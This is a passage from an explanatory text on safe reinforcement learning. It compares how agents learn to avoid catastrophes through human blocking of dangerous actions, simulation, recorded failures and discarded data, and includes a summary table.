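For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per catastrophe × 120 catastrophes, or a little over four hours. Once the learner had become good at avoiding the danger, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. Saunders and colleagues suggest having the learner look for catastrophes early on, possibly in simulation. In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2019) trained a reward function on a less deliberate human signal, pulse measurements that reflect people's automatic responses to risk.

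Simulation and recorded data let a robot learn from failures that happen elsewhere. A simulated robot can crash any number of times, but it learns only about the dangers its designers have modelled. Saunders and colleagues point out that simulating people accurately is infeasible for many tasks, and these are often the tasks where safety matters most. Recorded data can include real failures only if some robot has already had them.

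| Source of knowledge | Who or what has to fail |
|---|---|
| Stored failures (Lipton and colleagues) | The learner, early in training |
| Rules about nearby states (Marchesini and colleagues) | The learner, where the hand-written rules are incomplete |
| Blocked actions (Saunders and colleagues) | Nobody, if the person and the blocker catch every attempt |
| Simulation | A simulated robot |
| Recorded data | Whichever robot produced the recorded failures |

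Recorded failures can also disappear from an agent's stored data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025) uses an offline dataset to train a model of the robot's motion, a classifier for safe states and an estimator of constraint violations. The method then deliberately discards blocks of old data, either at regular intervals or when the reward falls too low. If a discarded block holds the only examples of a failure, later updates can no longer use them.
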